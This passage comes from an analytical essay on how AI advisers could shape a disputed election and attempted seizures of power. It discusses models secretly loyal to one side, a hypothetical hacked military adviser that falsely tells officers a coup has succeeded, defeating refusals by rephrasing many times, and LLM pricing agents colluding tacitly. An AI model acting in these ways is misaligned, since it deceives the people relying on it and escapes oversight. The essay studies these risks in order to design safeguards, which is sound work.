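Court orders are a bigger risk for the coalition than for the president, whose government employs the police and prosecutors. OpenAI (2025) says it gives users' content to American law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. It reports receiving 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosing data in 62 of those cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. One warrant for the coalition's account could expose its whole strategy, though such requests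 are few for companies with so many users. Anthropic promises in its commercial terms to warn the customer and help it narrow the request, unless the law forbids this.

People can also obtain conversations through private lawsuits. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news media, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The order did not affect business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The coalition's volunteers would therefore risk exposing its plans if they discussed them on personal accounts.

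Even a conversation with an AI about legal strategy may have no special protection. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps talks between lawyer and client out of court, did not cover a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), he refused protection because the exchanges were not confidential and the defendant's lawyers had not asked for them. FBI agents had found the 31 documents on devices they seized, so it made no difference what Anthropic stored. The Bloomberg Law commentary *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the same reasoning covers some business services. It advises companies to have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters, and the coalition would be wise to let its lawyers ask the questions.

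A company can also publish what users ask its model. In February 2026 OpenAI revealed that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The disclosure shows that a company can connect political requests to a government, interpret them and decide when to make them public. Most people would welcome that in this case, but in a disputed election each side would have to trust the company to do it fairly.

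### How a company could favour one side

A company could give one side a newer model, more computing power or fewer refusals. A small difference would be hard to notice but could matter. In the earlier ratio-form example, the president has a 40% chance of winning when an adviser multiplies both sides' strengths by 3.6. If the company gave the coalition slightly worse advice that multiplied its strength by only 2.7, his chance would rise to 47%.

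The coalition could test for crude bias by inventing a dispute, using separate accounts to request advice for each side, and having experts compare the answers without knowing which account each came from. This test would miss bias that appeared only in the real crisis.

Withdrawing the service would be easier to notice but just as hard to remedy in time. Anthropic normally has to give 30 days' notice to end a contract, which would outlast a ten-day crisis. But it can suspend a customer much faster if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its usage policy, the law forbids the service, or providing it would become materially more expensive. If the coalition objected, the contract would require 45 days of informal talks before arbitration. The coalition could ask a court for an urgent order, but the contract would give Anthropic wide discretion. Compensation would normally be limited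 to the previous year's fees and would not cover losses such as a missed chance to govern.

Hidden loyalty would be the hardest kind of favouritism to detect. Forethought warns that a model secretly loyal to one person could help that person fully while doing worse work for everyone else and giving opponents misleading advice. It recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internals and training data so they can look for hidden objectives. An opposition party could not carry out such an audit and would have to rely on someone else's. It could also put its most important questions to a second company's model, although the two models may agree because they share a mistake.

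### How similar the advice would be

In its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warned customers that other users might receive similar output. Experiments suggest that models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended questions and reported detailed results for 25. Those 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into two main clusters. Models from different companies sometimes used the same long phrases.

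*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined this result with 750 new time metaphors from 15 models. It argues that the original study used an undemanding benchmark and never measured how much people's answers vary. If 25 people also tended to compare time to a river, the models would be no more alike than the people.

The two studies make it plausible that rivals would get similar advice, but they don't show how similar, because neither is about strategy. A request for a metaphor has thousands of acceptable answers, while a strategic problem may have one best move, such as a lawsuit, that two competent advisers might both recommend. The president and the coalition would also ask different questions and supply different files, which could make their advice differ.

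A separate danger is that both sides make the same mistake. If two independent advisers each misjudge the army 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time. If both sides use one model that makes the same mistake for everyone, both could be wrong up to 10% of the time, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the error.

### Matching pennies

When both sides use the same model, each can ask what it would tell the other. Game theorists study the resulting problem with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

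Suppose the president is about to issue a decree postponing certification in either the north or the south. The coalition has one legal team, which can block the decree only if it is already in that province.

| | Lawyers in the north | Lawyers in the south |
|---|---|---|
| President acts in the north | Coalition wins | President wins |
| President acts in the south | President wins | Coalition wins |

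If the model always recommends the north, the coalition can ask it what a president should do, send the lawyers north and win every time. The president might foresee this and switch to the south, but the coalition can ask about that too. The model reasons equally far ahead for both sides, however many steps that is.

He can hold the coalition's chance of winning to 50% by tossing a fair coin. If he chooses the north with probability r, and the coalition knows r, its chance of winning is r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If he chooses the north 80% of the time, for example, the coalition wins 80% of the time. He could publicly announce that he was going to toss a fair coin without raising the coalition's chance above 50%, as long as he kept the result secret.

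The coalition could find out r without the company's help by putting the president's likely question to the model 101 times and counting the answers. If the model recommended the north 60% of the time, most of the answers would be the north in about 98% of such 101-question trials.

Asking the model to choose at random may not make the president's move unpredictable. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models kept repeating themselves even at settings that produce the most varied text, so he would do better to flip a coin or use a random number from his own computer. In the earlier two-by-two game, his 40% chance would fall to 20% if the coalition knew that he would postpone certification, and to 30% if it knew that he would approach the smallest party.

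Secret information also makes the advice he receives harder to predict. The coalition can copy his model but not the police reports he gives it, so it will predict the advice poorly whenever those reports would change it.

### Whether similar advisers would collude

Rivals with similar advisers might also learn to compete less aggressively without making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and researchers have tested it with AI agents that set prices for competing firms.

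*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. Small changes in their instructions changed the prices substantially.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of agents and how much they cared about future profits.

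| Competing agents | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two that ignore the future | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When the researchers paired a language model with a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error, the two never settled into sustained collusion in 1,000 rounds. By contrast, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly rewriting agents' instructions to raise their profits made collusion more stable, and that the agents carried the behaviour over to new markets.

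An election dispute has little in common with these markets. Firms set prices repeatedly, can see each other's prices, and both earn more if both charge more, whereas the president and the coalition are fighting once over one office. The comparison works better for two large parties that meet in parliament every year. Their advisers might each recommend keeping high barriers for new parties, because either side would expect retaliation if it lowered them. The pricing results suggest that this arrangement would be harder to sustain among five parties than among two or three. They don't show that buying advice from different AI companies would prevent it, since the mixed pair combined a language model with a very different kind of algorithm.

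### One message to every officer

Forethought's 2025 report describes a hypothetical military coup in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than those sold by other companies. A few senior officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the adviser. It then tells all military personnel at once that the coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. The plotters take the main government buildings without serious opposition from the military.

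The lie works because officers tend to join the side they expect others to join. In the earlier example, Colonel A joins a plot if he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Colonel B will. Suppose he starts at 20%, and his adviser reports that B has joined. If he believes that the adviser would report this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, his estimate rises to:

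0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

So he joins. If he believed those figures were 80% and 20%, his estimate would rise only to 50% and he would stay loyal. The better the adviser's record, the more damage a single false report can do. An equally reliable, independent second adviser outside the plotters' control could report that B was still loyal, which would bring A's estimate back to 20%.

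If everyone knows that the whole army uses one system, each officer can guess that the others have received the same message, so the message works much like a broadcast.

The scenario is fictional, and Forethought does not estimate how likely it is. It depends on officers believing an AI on a night when they could also phone one another or turn on the television. Real officers might hesitate, especially if they had trained for a compromised system. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, but in its story most officers chose the same supplier even though several were available.

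A shared adviser could also steer rivals without telling such an obvious lie. In the earlier showdown, both sides preferred any deal that gave the president's party between 30% and 50% of the stakes to fighting. An adviser trusted by both could tell them that the best available compromise was 32%, or that it was 48%. Both sides would be right to accept either deal rather than fight, and neither could easily discover that the company had chosen which side the deal favored.

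### The case for sharing an adviser

Having one company advise both sides also has advantages. Each side can check the model's answers about the law or the vote count by asking the same question. Both can see that they have the same model, which makes a deal easier, though either could also have a secret adviser. A single company can also apply the same restrictions to everyone, including any rule against helping to seize power, at least until the president switches to a more permissive company.

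The adviser could also act as a mediator. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a combination of moves at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own move. The plan is stable if each player does best by following the recommendation whenever the others follow theirs.

Suppose the president's supporters and the coalition's supporters both want to march on the electoral commission tonight. If both march, there will be a riot. The first number in each cell is the president's payoff and the second is the coalition's.

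| | Coalition marches | Coalition stays home |
|---|---|---|
| President's supporters march | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| President's supporters stay home | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The adviser chooses with equal probability among three plans: only the president's side marches, only the coalition marches, or both stay home. If it tells the president to march, he knows that the coalition is staying home, so marching gets him 7 instead of 6. If it tells him to keep his supporters home, the coalition is equally likely to march or stay home, so staying home gets him 4 on average and marching would get him 3.5. The coalition faces the same choices, so both sides do better by following the advice than by ignoring it. Each averages 5, and there is never a riot.

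Without a mediator, the two sides could each march with a probability of one third. Each would average about 4.7, and they would riot one night in nine. If a public coin toss decided who marches, there would be no riots, but each side would average only 4.5 because the two sides would never both stay home.

This depends on the company keeping each side's advice secret from the other. If the president learned that the adviser had told both sides to stay home, he would march and get 7 instead of 6. The company must therefore make its random choice in a way that neither side can reproduce by questioning the same model.

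It also depends on the company being fair. If the company always told the president's side to march and the coalition to stay home, the coalition would average only 2. The coalition would still do best to obey, since marching would cause a riot and leave it with nothing. Both sides following the advice is therefore no evidence that the company is impartial, and an outside auditor would need to check the odds it uses to choose its advice.

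A mediator adds nothing in matching pennies, because any gain for the president is a loss for the coalition. Mediation helps when both sides want to avoid the same outcome, such as a riot.

### Rules for lawyers, consultants and AI companies

Professionals who advise rivals have long faced these problems. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer from representing both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both clients agree. The rules usually apply one lawyer's conflict of interest to the whole firm. Consultants don't need a licence in most countries, so their duties come mainly from contracts.

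| | Lawyers | Consultants | Anthropic's business terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving both sides | Forbidden in the same lawsuit | Allowed unless a contract forbids it | Allowed |
| Keeping secrets | A professional duty, with legal privilege | A duty under the contract | A duty under the contract |
| Leaving during a dispute | After reasonable notice, and often only with the court's permission | As the contract says | 30 days' notice, or faster suspension in some cases |

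OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* bars a subcontractor's staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. Its *Data Processing Addendum* makes a narrower promise to customers, under which OpenAI acts as their data processor and has duties about handling data but no obligation to take their side.

Applying the lawyers' ban to AI companies would probably make matters worse. Each company has a huge number of customers, many of whom are suing or competing with one another. If a company could advise only one side of a political dispute, the president could hire all three leading companies first and leave the coalition with nothing better than an open-weight model. The usual reason for the ban is that a lawyer cannot forget one client's secrets while advising another. That reason is weaker for AI, because a model can advise one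 client without having access to another's secrets if the company keeps their data apart and doesn't train on it.

The company could separate its human staff into teams, as consultants do. Engineers who had spent months in the president's office connecting the model to government files should not also work for the coalition or see its account. The company could also tell every political customer that it serves their rivals, without naming anyone.

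Providing the model itself is more like running a telephone company, which serves both parties and owes them the same quality of line. An AI company could promise all the contestants in an election the same model version, prices and safeguards, and let an auditor compare the response times and refusal rates each one gets. The contestants would still have different budgets and private data, but the company would no longer be free to give any of them an extra advantage.

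The lawyers' rule on leaving a client could be adapted too. A company might agree not to cut off any party between the vote and the certification of the result without a court's permission, except to stop an immediate danger. A contract alone could not guarantee this, because Anthropic's terms let the company end the service immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it. A president who could issue an order like that of June 2026 could still make the company drop the coalition, so the guarantee would need a statute that also bound the government.

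## Whether wider access would make seizures of power less likely

A duty to serve both sides equally would not help the coalition in the invented republic if the company kept its best model off the market. Several proposals would give more people access to the strongest AI advisers, so that a president could not be the only politician with one. Critics reply that some of the people who gained access would be plotting to seize power.

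### Ways to widen access

How widely to share a capability depends on what it can do. Forethought would share strategic skill widely, ideally with the public, because it is useful to most people and wide sharing stops one side from gaining an overwhelming advantage. If public release would cause too much misuse or disruption, Forethought says the developer's staff and board, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of every political party should still have access. It would keep weapons development restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

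The risk of a coup is highest when only one person or group has a dangerous capability. Denying everyone access is safer only if nobody can bypass the restrictions, because the first person to do so would be the only one able to use it.

Public release is the simplest proposal. The coalition could buy access to the adviser on the same day as the president's office, and so could a local newspaper or a small party that no official would have thought to put on an access list. They would still have less money and less private data than the president.

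If public release is too risky, a company could at least give the model to the legislature, the courts and independent auditors. In the earlier timetable, the president's six-month lead and parliament's slower start gave him eight months before he faced equal advice, so he could finish any shorter process in that time. If parliament got the adviser on the same day as he did, he would still have two months, unless parliament could start using it as quickly as his office. Forethought suggests training for lawmakers and judges, custom tools, fellowships for technical experts, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

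Having several providers makes it much harder for the president to cut off the coalition's access, but easier for him to find a company that will give him a model without safeguards. Suppose there are three providers, and each has an independent 20% chance of giving in to pressure from him. The chance that all three cut off the coalition is only 0.8%, but the chance that at least one gives him such a model is 49%. With a single provider, both chances would be 20%. The 0.8% is too low if one government order can reach all three companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is probably right about access, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument.

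Disclosure would warn the coalition that the president might have an AI adviser, though it would not give the coalition one. Forethought wants companies to report what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. If some of this must stay secret, it wants legislators from all major parties to see the information and auditors to check that it is accurate. It also proposes treating logs of governments' own AI use as official records and having software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. But a faction that learns from disclosure how far behind it is could decide to act before the gap grows, as in Fearon's model of shifting power.

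Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than other people, or in a stronger form. Project Glasswing did this for software. A company providing political advice would struggle to judge which side was defending the constitution, but it could choose recipients by the office they hold. An electoral commission, a constitutional court and an all-party committee would have trouble seizing executive power, so the company could give them the adviser a few months before any politician's staff. The committee could use the time to find the public-disorder clause and ask parliament to repeal it. In the United States the order is closer to the reverse, since parts of the executive can see new models first.

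### Rules that make a model refuse

Companies can also train models to refuse to help with a seizure of power, whoever asks. They publish the rules in a document describing how the model should behave. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". They do not mention coups by name, though cancelling an election seems to fall under the last phrase.

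OpenAI issued a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying "faithful to human intent and oversight". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red lines are unchanged. Under a new note, the model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. This matters if a president divides an unlawful plan into innocent-looking parts and gives each to a different AI agent.

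Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that it requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. That rule concerns disasters far larger than a postponed certification in two provinces. Another rule in the constitution is more relevant to the republic: Claude must refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

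When only the president has an adviser, a rule that models must refuse to plan unlawful steps may be the main thing holding him back. His adviser raised his chance of staying in office from 40% to 70%. Suppose that 20 of those 30 points came from unlawful steps, such as keeping the judges out of their court. A model that refused to plan those steps would raise his chance only to 50%, through lawful manoeuvres. But if he had a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, the rule would bind only his opponents and widen his lead.

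When both sides use the same model, the rule removes unlawful options from both but may not affect them equally. The incumbent can do more within the law because he has ministers who can sign decrees. An overly broad rule could also hurt defenders. A committee rehearsing its response to a coup needs the model to play the plotter, and if the model refused to discuss coups at all, the committee would have to guess the plotter's moves itself.

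Models also have to keep refusing when a user persists. If a model refused an unlawful request 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased it 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting help at least once. A hundred attempts would be easy to spot if the requests were logged. Forethought recommends having several independent groups test the refusals, reviewing logs afterwards, and configuring models to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Most of these alerts would be false alarms, as with other coup warnings.

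### Unclear laws, lawful pressure and unjust rulers

The president says that disorder in two provinces justifies postponing certification, but the coalition says there is no disorder. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how a model should interpret the law when the parties contradict each other. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec says that a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. Here inaction would favour the president, because his ministry's lawyers can draft a decree without AI, while the coalition may need it to finish a petition on Friday night.

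A rule based on procedure would avoid part of the problem. The model could help either side argue its case in court, but refuse to help anyone defy the ruling or stop a court or parliament from meeting. This rule would have barred the model from helping with President Yoon's deployment of troops to the National Assembly, but it would have done little about the changes to Turkey's courts, because voters or elected officials approved every step.

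A company could go further and have its model refuse steps that are legal but harmful to democracy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company avoids judging instructions by its own view of what is good for society because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious objection when the company sells to every party in a country. But without such refusals, a model may help with a slow, legal move towards one-party rule, unless a step crosses a red line.

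Lobbying and coalition bargaining are hard for a similar reason. The president's offer of two ministries to the smallest party could end the coalition, but parties make such offers after many close elections. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibit manipulation aimed at particular people. Its model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. However, according to the same document, OpenAI's usage policies prohibit all political campaigning and lobbying. A party that obeyed those policies would lose much of its AI adviser's value, while the president could describe similar work as government business.

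Forethought points out that some misuse looks just like legal lobbying and can be recognized only over many sessions, so it wants companies to review patterns of use together with the user's role and duties. To do that for the coalition, the company would have to read the coalition's plans, which a customer with zero data retention is trying to prevent.

Resistance to a tyrant is the hardest case. Under one proposal, law-following AI, systems used in government would obey the law and not just their instructions. Researchers still have to decide which laws these systems should follow. A tyrant makes the laws, so a model that followed all of them might refuse to help workers organise a banned strike, and would have refused to help the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944.

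An exception that let a model help with coups against tyrants would be easy to abuse, because nearly every plotter says he is saving the country. Suppose that one in 20 requests for help with a coup is aimed at a real tyrant, and that the model classifies both tyrants and other rulers correctly 90% of the time. Only 32% of the plots it helped would be aimed at tyrants. The other 68% would be aimed at other rulers, some of them elected.

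This favours firmly refusing to plan coups while being willing to help people document abuses, organise peaceful protest and communicate privately, even where the ruler has banned these activities. But Forethought notes that tools that protect citizens from surveillance can also shield conspirators. Refusing to plan any coup would also leave some people under a dictator whom only a coup could have removed.

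### The argument for restriction

A colonel usually lacks the staff that a general could use to plan a coup, and a publicly available AI adviser would fill that role. More people could then attempt to seize power, although each attempt would face better-advised defenders.

Suppose one faction has exclusive access to the AI, has a 10% chance of attempting a coup in a given year, and would succeed in 70% of attempts. The yearly risk of a successful coup is 7%. Now suppose 20 factions have access to the same AI, each has a 2% chance of attempting a coup, and only 10% of attempts succeed because the defenders also have AI advice. The yearly risk is about 4%, but with 37 such factions it would be back above 7%. Wider access lowers the risk only if it reduces each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the expected number of attempts.

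Sharing also works poorly when defenders cannot act on what they learn. The table shows the average number of loopholes that the president can still use in the earlier example of a constitution with ten loopholes, assuming that each side finds two without an AI adviser and five with an adviser.

| Who has an AI adviser | Coalition can close all the loopholes it finds | Coalition can close a quarter of them |
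|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Only the president | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Both sides | 2.5 | 4.4 |

If the coalition can close every loophole it finds, giving it an AI adviser cancels 63% of what the president gained from his. If it can close only a quarter of them, the adviser cancels 13%. Sharing helps in both cases, but in the second case the republic would be far safer if nobody had an adviser.

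The broader argument for restriction concerns weapons. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* assumes that advanced AI may make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that the cost of training a given level of AI falls quickly. Some of these weapons may be impossible to defend against. If 1,000 groups could each build one, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one group doing so that year would be 63%. With ten groups, it would be 1%.

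Better defences might not be enough. An attacker can look for one weapon that nobody can stop, or release two pandemics at once to overwhelm a health system that is ready for one. If there were 20 possible weapons, and each independently had a 90% chance of being stoppable, the chance that all of them were stoppable would be about 12%. The essay mentions Helen Toner's proposal for "adaptation buffers", which would prepare society before dangerous abilities become widespread, but argues that preparation is unlikely to cover every threat.

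Deterrence is little reassurance, because it breaks down as the number of armed groups grows. Control also becomes harder the longer a government waits. If it starts early, it has to watch a few large companies, but once training is cheap it would have to watch thousands of small groups. It can later relax a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

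The essay concludes that some central authority would need "a strategic advantage over everyone else", and the author expects the American and Chinese governments to take that role. The essay suggests that this might be tolerable because, if AI made goods extremely cheap, even a few mildly altruistic rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a tiny share of their wealth. The author presents this argument as a question and would prefer a system that guaranteed everyone's rights from the start.

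A reader replying below the essay rejects the last step of the argument. The reader argues that people with power often want to dominate others, that this urge can be stronger than their altruism, and that citizens who cannot threaten their rulers cannot protect their comforts either. In the reader's view, ordinary people gained political influence because firearms let a peasant kill a knight. The reader therefore welcomes cheap weapons that favour attackers.

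The first half of the reply is convincing. A president who cancelled elections might keep paying generous pensions, but voters could not replace him if he stopped. The second half fails for the weapons the essay presents as most worrying. A peasant can aim a gun at the knight who oppresses him, but an engineered disease would also kill the peasant and his neighbours.

### Separating advice from weapons

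The case for restricting access is much stronger for weapons than for strategic advice. If nobody can defend against a weapon, giving it to more people does not make any one user less likely to succeed, but giving the coalition an adviser cut the president's chance of staying in office from 70% to 40%.

The essay's plan allows for this distinction. Ordinary people could use AI after a central authority had restricted its dangerous abilities. For example, they could have a superhuman medical researcher that could not help develop a biological weapon, and they might have a superhuman political adviser on the same terms. The remaining disagreement is over whether the authority must have better strategic advice than everyone else. If it must, the plan would create the exclusive access that Forethought wants to prevent.

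The same general model may be able to help users both split a coalition and design a weapon. Companies can separate these abilities with safeguards, as Anthropic does when it sells one model as two products, Fable and Mythos. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The safe way to share strategic advice may therefore be to offer it as a service on a company's servers, which makes the coalition dependent on that company.

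Some tasks also belong to both categories. Talking a guard into revealing a password is persuasion, but it also helps with hacking. A plan to hold the airport with two battalions is military as well as political. A company could refuse these requests and still help with court cases, votes and negotiations, which make up most of what the coalition needs.

### Dividing control of restricted models

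Some capabilities will remain restricted, so it matters who controls them. Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, though it acknowledges that a merger could ease the race between companies and improve security against theft. If a government did create a single project, legislative committees and courts should oversee it, ideally with allied countries. Several organisations should be able to sell access to its models, and no official should have too much power to act alone.

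Suppose five people hold keys to the strongest model and any three can unlock it. If each has an independent 10% chance of helping the president misuse it, the chance that at least three will help is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key-holder. But if the president appoints three of the five and they are loyal to him, the arrangement is no better than giving him the only key. To prevent this, the legislature, the courts and the opposition would each have to choose their own key-holders.

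Companies could also agree not to build advisers far beyond human ability. In their November essay, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If every company observed such a limit, the limit would restrict the advantage any president could get from a private arrangement. But a company that secretly broke it would have a larger lead than if its competitors had kept building more capable advisers.

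### Costs, and who could undo each proposal

| Proposal | One-sided access it addresses | Main cost | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of strategic advice | One side keeping the best adviser to itself | Plotters get the adviser too | The company or the government, unless the weights are public |
| Access for legislatures, courts and auditors | The executive's lead over the bodies that check it | Training, secure systems and more people who could leak | The company or the executive, unless a statute protects it |
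| Several providers | One company serving only one side | More suppliers to secure, one of which may be lax | A government that merges or controls them |
| Disclosure of internal models | A hidden lead | Lost trade secrets and some security risk | The company, if disclosure is voluntary |
| Defenders first | Plotters' head start over slow institutions | Other users have to wait | Whoever controls the list of defenders |
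| Refusal rules | Use of a lead for unlawful steps | Refusals of some lawful work | The company, or anyone with a version that lacks the rules |
| Divided control of restricted models | One official deciding who gets access | Slower decisions | Whoever appoints the key-holders |

Company rules are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, because circumstances will change rapidly. That is sensible for a new technology, but it means the rule against illegitimate power depends on the company's management. A president might also change a model's behaviour by changing the law. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid local versions of its consumer products from overriding its more important principles, except to comply with the law.

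In 2025 Forethought expected contract terms to be among the more durable protections, because a government cannot rewrite them on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports this. The department could not remove the company's last two bans, but it could turn to other suppliers.

Even a safeguard that a president can remove may be useful if he has to remove it in public. Suppose parliament had used an AI adviser for two years and the president cut off its access a week before the vote. Judges, journalists and army officers would see him do it, and each would know that the others had seen it.
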